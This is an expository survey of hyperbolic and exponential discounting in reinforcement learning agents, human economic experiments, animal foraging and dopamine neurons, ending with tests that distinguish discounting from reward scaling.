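Skalse and Abate prove that all three kinds of policy exist in any task that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps. They need this restriction because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so a reward of 1 at every step of an endless task would have infinite value. A resolute agent may have to act differently in the same state at different times because it measures every delay from the start.

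### A plan that always begins tomorrow

Lamont and colleagues programmed a hyperbolic agent that behaves naïvely in this sense. Their agent already knows its environment, so ignorance cannot explain its choices. At every step it can take an instant reward of 4, which returns it to the start. It can instead begin a six-move sequence that ends in a reward of 1,000.

At one setting of the hyperbolic discount parameter k, the agent planned at every step to take the reward of 4 once more and then make the six moves, but it never made them. It collected a total reward of 792 over 200 steps, while an agent that kept making the six moves would have collected 33,000. In the exponential runs, Lamont and colleagues found no step where the agent departed from its previous plan.

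At k = 10, the hyperbolic agent values starting now at 1000/51 ≈ 19.6 and taking the 4 first at 4 + 1000/61 ≈ 20.4. It values postponing for two steps at only 18.4, so it takes the 4 now and plans to start on the next step. One step later, it faces the same numbers and postpones again.

An exponential agent could not plan to postpone once and then start. If postponing once were better than starting now, postponing twice would be better than postponing once, by γ times the first margin, so the agent would plan never to start. Both agents would take the reward of 4 at every step and would differ only in their plans.

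### Inferring the reward of a hyperbolic agent

If an exponential agent has a fixed γ and chooses by softmax, an observer can determine its reward function from its choices up to potential-based shaping. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for naïve and sophisticated agents with any discount function, provided that they choose by softmax and the task ends. For these agents, the observer can determine the reward up to a modified form of shaping, which changes the agent's value estimates for all actions in a state by the same amount.

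The modified form is harder to compute. Suppose an action leads immediately to state X, and the designer adds 500 to the reward for entering X and subtracts 1,000 one step later. At k = 1, the loss is weighted by 1/2, so the two changes cancel and the agent's choice stays the same. If X is one step further away, the weights are 1/2 and 1/3, and the gain of 250 no longer cancels the loss of 333. No fixed pair of amounts works at every distance, so the designer has to work out the changes backwards from the end of the task.

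As with exponential agents, rewards that cancel under one discount function may not cancel under another. At γ = 0.9, the loss one step after entering X counts as 900, so the added rewards lower the value of entering X by 400.

Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity can make the optimal policy impossible to identify from behaviour in nearly every task that ends. The result holds if some action makes some state more or less likely and the hyperbolic agent's weight at a delay of one step differs from γ. For any true reward function, another then produces the same behaviour in the hyperbolic agent but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting.

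This matters most when someone infers a person's values and then uses a more patient agent to pursue them. Even if the observer knows the person's discount function exactly, the inferred reward function can lead the new agent to choose actions that serve those values poorly. Like the earlier results on shaping, this is a worst-case result, and it doesn't establish which of the three policies best describes people.

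### Present bias and long-run patience

Economists often use a simpler rule, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, that also produces preference reversals. It gives an immediate reward a weight of 1 and a reward t steps away a weight of β·δ^t. Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of every future reward. A β below 1 is called present bias.

With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, a reward of 2 after two steps is worth 0.97, so the agent takes a reward of 1 now instead. If both rewards are delayed by five more steps, β applies to both and cancels. The later reward is worth 1.62 times as much as the sooner one, so the agent waits.

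An agent with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.6 also takes the 1 now, but it makes the same choice when both rewards are far away. Both agents give a reward one step ahead the same weight, 0.54, but the first discounts steeply only between the present and the next step, while the second discounts steeply at every step.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, examined whether a researcher can use ordinary choice data to tell such agents apart. If the agent is assumed to be sophisticated and no further assumptions are made, every pair of values for β and δ fits the data with its own set of payoffs, just as every discount factor did in the standard model.

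Two exclusion restrictions, each setting the immediate payoff equal in two situations with different futures, usually leave a finite number of possible pairs of discount parameters. A task with ten states and no final period could still have as many as 100 such pairs. In a three-period example, two suitable restrictions leave only one.

Abbring and colleagues conclude that, even there, researchers can estimate the product βδ precisely but β and δ separately only poorly. In the second period, the agent looks only one step ahead, so its choices depend on βδ alone. Separating β from δ requires first-period choices, which also depend on the reward two steps away, with weight βδ². This weight can differ little between pairs of β and δ that have the same product. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9 it is 0.486, and with β = 0.675 and δ = 0.8 it is 0.432, although the product is 0.54 in both cases.

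Their empirical example concerned household purchases of margarine. The version posted in 2025 omits the results of this example because the authors no longer had access to the data. The public support for the conclusion therefore comes from the structure of the equations and simulations of a three-period model.

Abbring and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the restrictions, which capture preference reversals only indirectly. They suggest looking for evidence that people willingly limit their own future options. In the gym example, a sophisticated agent would accept a contract that required it to exercise after buying, because the whole plan is worth 1 from the start. An exponential agent with γ below 0.59 would refuse the contract.

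### Uncertainty about a constant risk

If γ is the chance of surviving each step, exponential discounting suits an agent that faces a constant, known risk. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that an agent unsure of the size of the risk may have reason to discount hyperbolically, so hyperbolic discounting need not reflect weakness of will.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* sets out his derivation. The chance of surviving to time t is again e^(−λt), but the agent does not know the hazard rate λ. It believes that small values are more likely than large ones, with probability density (1/k)·e^(−λ/k), which has a mean of k. Its overall chance of surviving to time t is the average over all possible hazard rates:

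∫₀^∞ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt).

Other beliefs about the hazard rate give other discount functions. If the agent considers every hazard rate from 0 to k equally likely, the weight at delay t is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). If it is certain of one rate, the weight decays exponentially with delay.

The curve flattens because the longer the agent survives, the more likely it is that the risk per step is low. Suppose the chance of surviving a step is either 0.5 or 0.99, and the agent considers both equally likely. Its chance of surviving the first step is 0.745. If it survives ten steps, the 0.5 case is almost ruled out, and its chance of surviving the next step is about 0.99.

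Uncertainty about the hazard rate explains why an agent might prefer a reward of 1 now to a reward of 2 two steps later, yet prefer the 2 when both are far away, but not why it would later abandon a plan to wait for the 2. With k = 1, an agent that has survived five steps should lower its expected hazard rate from 1 to 1/6. Its discount function becomes 1/(1 + t/6), so a reward of 2 after two steps is worth 1.5 and the agent still waits. It would abandon the plan only if it returned to its original belief about the hazard rate, as it might if each decision brought a new and unknown risk.

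### Building hyperbolic values from exponential ones

Q-learning and similar methods cannot learn hyperbolic values directly, because their updates multiply the value of the next state by a constant γ, and hyperbolic discounting has no such constant factor.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* gets around this with the identity

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1+kt).

At k = 1, the hyperbolic weight for a delay of two steps is 1/3, which equals the average of the exponential weight γ² over all γ from 0 to 1. Since a return is a sum of weighted rewards, the hyperbolic value of a policy is likewise an average of its exponential values.

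The average also explains preference reversal. In the choice between 1 now and 2 after two steps, waiting has the higher discounted value for every γ above 0.707, which is 29 per cent of the range. Delaying both rewards by five steps leaves this threshold unchanged but shrinks the contribution of low discount factors the most, because a distant reward is worth almost nothing at a low γ. Without the delay, the part of the range below 0.707 contributes 0.471 in favour of the sooner reward, and the part above it contributes 0.138 in favour of the later one. With the delay, these contributions fall to 0.005 and 0.089, so the later reward has the higher average value.

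The algorithm replaces the integral with a finite sum:

1. Choose a set of discount factors, most of them close to 1.
2. Use Q-learning to estimate each action's value at every one of these discount factors, with one neural network that has a separate output for each.
3. Multiply each estimate by the distance to the next discount factor and by the weight (1/k)·γ^(1/k − 1), then add the results.
4. Take the action with the highest total.

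The weight in step 3 comes from rewriting the integral in an equivalent form with γ^t instead of γ^(kt), so the algorithm can use ordinary exponentially discounted values.

The approximation is least accurate at long delays. Learning becomes unstable as γ approaches 1, so the designer has to cap γ below 1. With k = 1 and a cap of 0.99, even an exact sum gives a reward 100 steps away only 36 per cent of its hyperbolic weight.

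The identity also assumes that the agent follows the same policy for every γ. Ordinary Q-learning instead assumes, for each γ, that the agent's later actions will be optimal for that γ. The two assumptions give the same values when the agent makes only one decision, but can give different values in longer tasks.

### Results in Pathworld and Atari

The researchers first tested the method in Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice between paths. Path i is i² steps long and pays i at the end, so larger rewards take disproportionately longer to reach. During training, the agent faced no risk of dying. In the test, each episode had its own hidden hazard rate, drawn from the distribution in Sozou's derivation with k = 0.05, and the agent could die before reaching the reward.

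The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single γ. An agent tuned to γ = 0.975 still chose the best path but misestimated the values of the others. By the formulas, the tenth path is worth 1.67 under the true risk but 0.80 at γ = 0.975.

This test favoured the hyperbolic agent because its discount function matched the distribution of risks exactly. Its error was 0.493 when k was twice the correct value, and 0.814 when k was half the correct value, worse than the best single γ. When the hazard rate came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's assumption about the risk was wrong, and a well-chosen γ did almost as well. The error was 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

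The researchers then added the method to Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN, and compared this hyperbolic version with the original on 19 Atari games. The hyperbolic version did better on 14 of them. To find out why, they trained another version that learned values at all the same discount factors but chose its actions using only one, and it performed nearly as well.

The improvement on Atari therefore came mainly from learning values over many horizons rather than from acting on hyperbolically discounted values. Learning the extra values served as an auxiliary task, a prediction task that helps a network learn even if the agent never acts on the predictions. Because all the outputs shared most of the network, learning to predict returns over many horizons could improve the features used to compute the values the agent did act on.

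The auxiliary task improved a simpler agent, C51, on nine of ten games, but on four of ten it worked badly with Rainbow's method of replaying surprising experiences more often. The comparisons used three training runs per game. They also provide little evidence about whether hyperbolic discounting helps under uncertain risk, because Atari games contain little of the kind of risk that would justify it.

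### Learning how to combine horizons

A hyperbolic agent uses fixed weights to combine its exponentially discounted values. In 2026, Samiei and colleagues had an agent learn the weights instead and vary them from state to state. The agent keeps a table of action values for each discount factor, and a small network assigns each table a share of the total weight. Training adjusts these shares so that the combined values predict the undiscounted return.

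The agent was tested on three grid tasks in succession, with 4,000 episodes of each. It first collected 40 scattered rewards, then looked for a single goal among lava cells. In the third task, it had to reach a jackpot worth 36 before the jackpot disappeared, and also collect eight small rewards worth 4 in total. Agents with a fixed γ had generally needed longer effective horizons on the later tasks. Horizons of 32 to 512 steps had worked best on the second task, and 128 steps on the third.

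The adaptive agent scored between 36 and 40 out of 40 in every run. On the first task, it gave most weight to discount factors that had worked well on their own, and on the second it did so in eight of ten runs. On the third, it favoured discount factors that did worse on their own in five runs. The agent still reached the jackpot every time, even when an agent with the same fixed γ failed, but it often missed some small rewards.

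Samiei and colleagues also helped the agent by choosing a learning rate for each task and restarting exploration at every switch, so it did not have to detect that the task had changed. They did not compare the agent with other methods that adjust γ during training, and the tables would not scale to large problems.

Such an agent has no single discount factor for an observer to recover. Its weights can make it patient in one state and impatient in another, even if both states offer the same rewards.

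### Treating a hyperbolic person as exponential

A more accurate model of someone's discounting does not always lead to better decisions. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin et al., 2025) studies an AI system, such as an app that encourages physical therapy, that helps a person reach a distant goal. At each step, the system can do nothing or intervene to make the person temporarily more far-sighted. To decide, it has to predict whether the person would otherwise settle for a nearer but smaller reward.

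The people in the study were simulated agents with hyperbolic discounting. Moore and colleagues looked for a γ that would let the system model them as exponential without missing a necessary intervention. Their choice was

γ = 1/(1+k),

which matches the hyperbolic weight at a delay of one step. Hyperbolic discounting is steepest over that first step, so an exponential agent with this γ is at least as impatient in every comparison. At k = 1, γ is 0.5. A common alternative sets the hazard rate to its mean and gives γ = e^(−k), or 0.37, which is more impatient than necessary.

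Suppose a person with k = 1 can have a reward of 0.3 now or reach the goal, worth 1, after two steps. The person values the goal at 0.33 and waits. The exponential model values it at 0.25 and wrongly predicts that the person will take the immediate reward, which leads to an unnecessary intervention. If the immediate reward is 0.4, the person takes it, as the model predicts.

Moore and colleagues prove that the system never misses a necessary intervention if each move has only one possible outcome, there are no rewards along the way, the person never chooses at random, and the system is built on the assumption that an intervention makes the person fully patient. They then relax several of these conditions in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 8 to 20 states, where the system has to learn what each action leads to.

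In Moore and colleagues' simulations, the exponential model earned more reward than the hyperbolic one, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically and the system had their discount rate, k. The hyperbolic model predicted their values more accurately on average, but its errors caused more missed interventions. It was also far slower to compute, and using more samples to approximate the hyperbolic values did not bring its reward up to the exponential model's. When the hyperbolic model was given the true effects of each action, it performed as well as a system that had complete information about the person.

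The comparison depends on more than the shape of the discount function. The hyperbolic model used the true effect of an intervention, while the exponential model assumed the largest possible effect, which also encourages it to intervene. Every episode began in a state where intervening was the right choice, and an unnecessary intervention carried a penalty of only 0.1, compared with a loss of 1 if the person settled for the smaller reward. These conditions favor erring toward intervention, although intervening at every step did badly.

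Moore and colleagues also left preference reversals out of their model, so their simulated people never made a plan and then abandoned it. They say it is unclear whether a system that models people as exponential discounters could plan interventions that help them commit to a goal in advance. An exponential agent doesn't need such help because its preferences don't reverse as time passes.

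## What research on human and animal choice shows

Moore and colleagues simulated the people in their study, so they knew exactly what each outcome was worth to each person. An experimenter studying real people knows the amounts and delays on offer, but not how much each amount is worth to the chooser. Someone who takes $100 today over $110 in a year may care little about next year or see little difference between $100 and $110.

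### How utility curvature inflates the discount rate

Economists call the value of an amount to the chooser its utility. For most people an extra dollar adds less utility the more dollars they already have, which makes the utility function concave. Suppose a person is indifferent between x_S now and x_L after some delay, and D is their discount factor for the whole delay. Then

u(x_S) = D·u(x_L), so D = u(x_S)/u(x_L).

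An experimenter who assumes linear utility estimates D as x_S/x_L. If u is concave and u(0) = 0, the ratio of the utilities is closer to 1 than the ratio of the amounts, so the estimate of D is too low and the estimated discount rate is too high. When u(x) = x^α, with α between 0 and 1, the estimate is D^(1/α).

A person with α = 0.5 and a one-year D of 0.95 (a discount rate of 5.3 per cent) is indifferent between $100 now and $110.80 in a year, so the experimenter concludes that the rate is 10.8 per cent. An observer who doesn't know that a designer took the square root of an agent's rewards makes the same mistake.

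The size of the error also depends on what people compare the money with. If the square-root function applies to a person's total wealth, and they have $10,000 in the bank, utility is almost linear over the range of these payments. Indifference between $100 and $110.80 would then imply a D of 0.903, close to the 0.9025 that the linear assumption gives.

### Measuring utility alongside discounting

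One remedy is to measure utility with a separate task. In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) gave 253 Danish adults choices between earlier and later payments and between lotteries. Under expected utility theory, which assumes that people weight the utility of each prize by its probability, someone who prefers a sure $100 to an even chance of $200 or nothing has concave utility. The average annual discount rate was about 10 per cent when the researchers used the lottery choices to estimate utility, compared with about 25 per cent when they assumed it was linear.

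Andersen, Harrison and colleagues used the same approach in a later experiment, reported in *Discounting Behavior and the Magnitude Effect* (2011). They gave each participant 40 lottery choices and 40 delay choices, with a 10 per cent chance of real payment for one choice of each kind. In one lottery pair, the safer option paid 1,600 or 2,000 kroner and the riskier one paid 100 or 3,850. At even odds, the safer lottery pays 175 kroner less on average, so a person who still prefers it shows some curvature in their utility function.

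Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, avoided lotteries. They let 97 students divide tokens between an earlier and a later payment, and made later tokens worth more by varying amounts. Someone with linear utility should put every token on one date, while someone with concave utility should usually split them. If each token moved to the later date earns interest at rate i, a person with u(x) = x^α chooses amounts that satisfy

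(x_S/x_L)^(α−1) = D·(1 + i).

Andreoni and Sprenger estimate α from how strongly the split responds to i, and D from the remaining tilt towards the earlier date. At D = 0.95 and i = 0.2, a person with α = 0.5 takes 77 cents early for every dollar taken late, while a person with α = 0.9 takes only 27 cents. They found utility close to linear and annual discount rates of roughly 25 to 35 per cent.

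Researchers can also design the choice so that utility cancels. *Measuring Discounting without Measuring Utility* (Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) does this by keeping the size of the payments constant and varying only when they arrive. An experimenter might ask a person to name the week at which $10 every week until then is as good as $10 every week from then until the end of the year. Every payment has the same utility, so u($10) appears on both sides and drops out. The discount weights before the chosen week therefore have the same sum as the weights after it.

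A person who doesn't discount would answer 26 weeks. If discounting is exponential, an answer of 25 weeks implies a one-year discount factor of about 0.86, and an answer of 24 weeks implies about 0.73. The method needs no utility function, but a small error in the answer changes the estimated discount factor a good deal. The method also assumes that a payment in one week adds the same utility whatever the person receives in the other weeks.

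### Whether risk and time share a utility function

Using lotteries to correct for utility curvature works only if the same curvature governs choices under risk and choices over time. It may not. A person may dislike a gamble because they would regret losing or because they misjudge the odds, and neither has anything to do with how they value $110 next year. Andreoni and Sprenger's token task also showed much less curvature than lottery tasks usually do. If lotteries overstate curvature, the correction is too large and makes people look more patient than they are.

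In a companion paper, *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (2012), Andreoni and Sprenger compared how people divided money between a sooner and a later payment when both were certain and when each had an independent 50 per cent chance of arriving. Halving both probabilities halves the value of every division, so under discounted expected utility people should divide the money the same way in both cases, but they split it much more evenly when the payments were risky.

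The results have another possible explanation. Because the draws were independent, splitting the money made a person less likely to end up with nothing, and people may value that insurance for its own sake. Such a person still violates the standard theory, but does not necessarily have one utility function for risk and another for time. The distinction matters for measuring discounting, since the discount rate estimated from the Danish data was 25 or 10 per cent depending on the utility function used.

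### The magnitude effect

Thaler (1981), in *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, asked people how much money they would want later to make waiting as attractive as a given prize now. These are the median answers for a one-year wait. The rate is continuously compounded, so it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later amount to the earlier one.

| Prize now | Amount wanted in a year | Implied annual rate | Implied one-year discount factor |
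|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $60 | 139% | 0.25 |
| $250 | $350 | 34% | 0.71 |
| $3,000 | $4,000 | 29% | 0.75 |

*Exponential discounting anomalies* (Collins) also gives 139 per cent for the $15 prize. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* (Talmi and Pine, 2012) gives 39 per cent, which the arithmetic rules out, and describes the year-end amounts as the immediate ones.

This is the magnitude effect, in which people appear to discount small amounts more steeply than large ones. No single discount factor applied to the dollar amounts can produce it, because multiplying both amounts by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. Thaler's small prize also shows the familiar decline in the discount rate as the delay grows. To give up $15 now, people wanted a median of $30 after three months or $100 after three years, which correspond to annual rates of 277 and 63 per cent.

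### Why larger amounts might look less discounted

Utility curvature can explain the effect only if doubling an amount multiplies its utility by more when the amount is large. A power function such as the square root doesn't meet this condition, because doubling multiplies utility by the same factor at every size. A logarithm predicts the opposite of the effect. With u(x) = log(1 + x) and D = 0.8, a person would want $31 later in place of $15 now, but more than $9,300 later in place of $1,500 now. The function u(x) = x + 20√x, which is concave throughout, does meet the condition. Doubling $15 multiplies this utility by 1.51, while doubling $1,500 multiplies it by 1.80.

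A fixed cost of waiting could explain the effect of reward size without any curvature in utility. Suppose people discount the later reward by a factor D and also want a fixed sum F for waiting, so that the equivalent immediate reward is x_S = D·x_L − F, where x_L is the later reward. With D = 0.758 and F = $30, this formula matches Thaler's answers for $15 and $3,000 and predicts $370 for the $250 prize, where the median answer was $350. It fits less well at other delays. For $15 now and a wait of three months, the formula with the same values predicts about $49, but people asked for $30.

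Andersen and colleagues show that a small fixed premium can distort estimates of discount rates. If a person wants $1 extra to give up $10 today, however long the wait, the implied annual rate is 1,178 per cent for a wait of three days and 19 per cent for a wait of 181 days. If they want the same $1 to give up $100, the rates for the same waits are 121 and 2 per cent. These choices look like hyperbolic discounting with a magnitude effect, although the person applies the same rule every time.

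Rounding has a similar effect. Andersen and colleagues examined an experiment by Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter in which 27 people wrote down the amounts that would make them indifferent. Of the 1,620 answers, 95.6 per cent were whole dollars. Someone with a true discount rate of 10 per cent who rounds up to the next dollar will seem extremely impatient when the amount is small and the wait is short.

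To avoid this problem, Andersen and colleagues used larger sums. They offered 89 Danes choices based on 1,500 kroner (about $300) and another 109 Danes choices based on 3,000 kroner (about $600). They found only a small magnitude effect, which they could detect only after allowing for unobserved differences between people. The effect disappeared when they added choices in which both payments came later, as one would expect if people demand a fixed premium for giving up money today. But both sums were fairly large, and one was only twice the other, so the experiment is weak evidence against a large difference between $15 and $3,000.

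People may also mistakenly focus on how much money they gain by waiting rather than on the percentage gain. Waiting for £20 instead of £10 and waiting for £110 instead of £100 both earn £10, but the first is a gain of 100 per cent and the second a gain of 10 per cent. Someone who thinks mainly about the extra pounds will ask for similar bonuses in both cases, and so will seem to discount the £10 more steeply than the £100.

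Anvari, Verdeș and Marchiori (2022), in *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task*, tested this idea in four online studies. They told participants that they were due a tax refund of £15 or £1,500, and asked what bonus would make waiting three months as good as immediate payment. The magnitude effect was weaker among participants who stated the bonus as a percentage than among those who stated it in pounds. The refunds were imaginary, and the researchers changed their planned analysis because the answers were very skewed, though they report that the planned version led to the same conclusions.

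Discounting and utility alone do not explain why the answers differ, because a bonus of £15 on £15 is the same outcome as a bonus of 100 per cent.

Another proposal is that people exert more self-control when more money is at stake, and so resist the immediate payment more often. On this view, a person's patience changes with the amount. But both versions of the refund question involved the same £1,500, so self-control alone would not explain why the wording mattered. More than one of these explanations can be true, and a larger premium for small amounts is consistent with all of them.

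### Evidence from other animals

According to Talmi and Pine, experiments with rats, pigeons and nonhuman primates have mostly failed to find a magnitude effect with food rewards, although they cite one exception. In people, the effect is unreliable for losses and in some studies levels off once the amounts are fairly large.

The difference between species fits explanations that involve money and arithmetic, such as rounding or thinking about the extra pounds, but doesn't establish them, because the experiments differ in other ways too. A pigeon learns the delays through repeated experience and eats the reward when it arrives, while a person usually reads about a payment months away. In *Economics and Psychology*, Rubinstein criticizes more broadly economists who cite animal experiments in support of hyperbolic discounting. He calls the connection between pigeons and people "rather tenuous",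 since an animal probably doesn't understand its choice as a person does.

### Discounting as the price of time

An animal that eats several times an hour has reason to avoid long waits because it could be finding food elsewhere. Ecologists have long modelled foragers as maximising food per unit of time. Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, work out how such a forager's choices would look to an experimenter who assumes that it discounts future rewards.

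Suppose a reward r takes time t to obtain. Between one such opportunity and the next, the animal spends time T on other things and earns R from them. If it takes the reward every time, it earns (r + R)/(t + T) per second. The immediate reward V that would be just as good has to produce the same rate without using any time:

(V + R)/T = (r + R)/(t + T).

Solving for V gives

V = (r − ρt)/(1 + t/T), where ρ = R/T.

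Here ρ is the rate at which the animal earns reward elsewhere, so ρt is the reward it gives up by waiting, which acts much like a step cost. If the animal earns nothing elsewhere, the formula reduces to r/(1 + t/T). This is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1/T, where T is the time between opportunities. An experimenter would therefore measure a value of k even though the animal has no discount function.

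The magnitude effect follows from the term ρt, which subtracts the same amount from any reward and so takes a smaller share of a larger one. If T and t are both ten seconds and ρ is 0.1 per second, a reward of 2 is worth 0.5 now, or 25 per cent of its size, while a reward of 20 is worth 9.5, or 47.5 per cent. If ρ is zero, both rewards are worth 50 per cent of their size and the effect vanishes. This could help explain why the effect rarely appears in animal experiments where nothing can be earned between trials, though Sutlief and colleagues present it as common to animals and people.

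The same agent can look patient in one setting and impatient in another, even when the two rewards and their delays are the same. In an example based on their paper, it chooses between 2.5 units after 2.5 seconds and 5 units after 8.5 seconds, and then waits six seconds for the next choice. With no other income, always taking the later option earns 0.345 units per second and always taking the sooner one earns 0.294, so it takes the later one. If it can also earn 2.4 units during each six-second gap, the later option earns 0.510 per second and the sooner one earns 0.576, so it takes the sooner one.

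### Where animals fall short of the best rate

Animals don't maximise reward rate in every kind of choice. Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler (2014), in *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, describe experiments that kept the length of each trial fixed. An animal that took the sooner reward had to wait longer afterwards, so both options took the same total time and the larger reward always gave the higher rate. Animals still often chose the smaller, sooner reward.

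Under an alternative theory, animals maximise the ratio of reward size to delay (r/t) for the next reward and ignore any delay after it. This explains some foraging behaviour, but it is equivalent to hyperbolic discounting with an infinite discount rate k, and experiments always find a finite k.

Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues (2014) proposed a compromise in *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time*. In their theory, an animal estimates its usual reward rate from a limited stretch of recent experience, then picks the option that gives the best rate over that stretch plus the coming delay. The formula has the same form as the one above, with the length of remembered experience in place of T. An animal that looks further back would therefore seem more patient. They also assume that animals fail to learn about waits that follow a reward, which would explain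 the results of the fixed-length trials.

Sutlief and colleagues tried to explain why animals choose almost optimally when they can only accept or refuse a single offer, but take the smaller, sooner one too often when they have to pick between two. They calculated how an agent would choose if it misjudged various times and rewards. The agent showed the same pattern when it gave too little weight to time spent outside the current option but still judged the outside reward rate correctly.

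In the example with no other income, an agent that mistakes the six-second gap for three seconds values the sooner option at 0.455 per second and the later one at 0.435. It therefore takes the sooner option, although the later one is better. It still accepts or refuses single offers correctly, since those decisions depend only on whether the offer's own rate exceeds the outside rate. An experimenter could attribute the error to steep discounting, but it comes from misjudging the length of the gap.

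The paper tests this hypothesis against the general pattern of earlier findings rather than new data, so other errors might fit individual experiments better. The account also applies less naturally to questions like Thaler's, because a forager gives up other food while it waits, but a person who agrees to receive $60 next year can earn money in the meantime.

### Several timescales in dopamine neurons

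Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a pattern much like the error signal that temporal-difference learning uses to update its estimates. In the standard model, all of these neurons share one discount factor, γ. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, present evidence that the discount factor varies from neuron to neuron.

A single discounted value confounds a reward's size with its delay. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 8 after three steps has a value of 1, the same as a reward of 1 now. If a learner also stores values at γ = 0.9, the delayed reward has a value of 5.83 at that rate, while the immediate one still has a value of 1. For a single reward, the ratio of the two values is (0.9/0.5)^t, which depends only on the delay t. The learner can therefore calculate the delay from the ratio, and then the size of the reward.

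In a 2023 preprint, Masset and colleagues report training mice to associate four odours with water delivered after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Of the 78 dopamine neurons they recorded, 50 met their criteria for analysis. Some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. Exponential curves fitted individual neurons better than hyperbolic ones, with an average discount factor of 0.56 per second and a standard deviation of 0.21. A reward two seconds away keeps 12 per cent of its weight at a discount factor of 0.35, one standard deviation below the average, and 59 per cent at 0.77, one standard deviation above it.

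The researchers could use the neurons' combined responses to estimate when the water would arrive. Assuming that discount factors differed between neurons worked better than assuming a single one at three of the four delays, but not at 0.6 seconds. The researchers also recorded 43 of the neurons while the mice moved along a virtual track towards a reward. The neurons' discount factors in the two tasks were correlated (r = 0.45), which suggests that a neuron's discount factor depends partly on the cell itself and not only on the task.

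Discounting also varies within the brains of rats and monkeys. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, dopamine signals discount future rewards more quickly in the upper, outer part of the striatum than in the lower part. In *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons*, a discount factor (γ) of 0.66 best described one monkey neuron, and a γ of 0 best described another.

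An average of exponential discount curves can look hyperbolic, as it did in the agents that learn over many horizons. Brains could therefore produce hyperbolic choices from neurons that each discount exponentially. The mouse experiments didn't test this, because the mice were not choosing between sooner and later rewards. Masset told Harvard MCB that the next step is to understand how the brain uses this mechanism in real decisions.

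### Where the comparison with artificial agents fails

Someone who sees only choices has the same difficulty separating discounting from reward magnitude in people as in reinforcement learning agents. An agent's designer can also read its γ and reward code, but no one can observe a person's utility function directly, so methods that use lotteries, token budgets or weekly payments each rely on an assumption about how people value money.

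Even a well-chosen formula may not give a stable estimate of a person's discount rate. Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023), in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, fitted 11 models to data from three earlier experiments. When they estimated a model's parameters for the same person from different sets of choices, the estimates generally correlated only weakly. They also simulated choices from known parameters and tried to recover those parameters. Recovery was very good for some models and very poor for others, and it also depended on the choice of questions. A difference between two people's estimated discount rates may therefore come partly from the questions they were asked.

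Money brings complications that a reward signal doesn't have. A person who can borrow at 5 per cent should choose a later payment over an earlier one whenever waiting earns more than that, however impatient they are, because they can borrow to spend today. They may also take the earlier payment because they doubt that the experimenter will send the later one. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can't borrow against future reward, and it has no reason to treat a later reward as uncertain unless the environment sometimes fails to deliver it.

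If an artificial agent shows the magnitude effect, becoming more patient when the nominal amounts grow in proportion, γ alone can't explain this, because scaling all rewards equally doesn't change the optimal policy. The designer should look for reward clipping or squashing, a step cost that stayed the same while the amounts grew, or a fault in learning.

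## Tests that separate the causes

Several experiments, including scaling the reward amounts, can show why an agent takes the sooner option. Each changes one feature of the choice, and the expected result depends on the cause.

Most of these experiments require retraining, which is the main obstacle to running them. A typical policy takes the state as input but not the size of the rewards, so if a designer doubles the later reward after training, the agent behaves exactly as before. Lengthening the route to the reward causes a similar problem, since the agent has no experience of the added states. The designer therefore has to train new agents for each condition, preferably several, so that chance differences between training runs are not mistaken for effects of the condition.

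The exception is an agent whose input includes the amounts and delays, because a designer can question it much as a psychologist questions a person. *TestBED* (2026), a toolkit for designing informative experiments, includes such a procedure for human participants. It uses 20 questions, each offering a choice between some amount today and 100 after a number of days, to estimate a discount rate and the noise in the answers. Its model has no term for utility curvature, so if an agent learned from the square roots of the amounts, the procedure would tend to overestimate the agent's discount rate.

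Before retraining anything, the designer should log the rewards that reach the learning algorithm after all clipping and rescaling. This takes little work and may be enough to identify the cause. In the tests below, predictions without a named study are deductions from the discounting formulas, not findings about trained agents.

### Changing the delay

In the ten-step example, an agent with γ = 0.9 and a later reward of 2 behaves the same as an agent with γ = 0.99 and a later reward of 0.771. If the wait changes but the rewards stay the same, their predicted behaviour differs.

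| Wait for the later reward | Sooner choices at γ = 0.9, L = 2 | Sooner choices at γ = 0.99, L = 0.771 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 55.7% |
| 10 steps | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| 20 steps | 68.1% | 59.1% |

Removing the wait separates the explanations better than doubling it. An observer would need about 310 choices with a twenty-step wait, but only about 30 with no wait, to keep the risk of picking the wrong explanation at 5 per cent. If an agent still prefers the formerly sooner outcome when both arrive together, discounting does not explain that preference.

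These figures assume softmax choice at a known temperature. If the temperature T is unknown, a third delay makes up for it. Write g(d) for the log-odds of choosing the sooner option when the wait is d steps, which equal (r_S − r_L·γ^d)/T. Then

[g(20) − g(10)] / [g(10) − g(0)] = γ^10.

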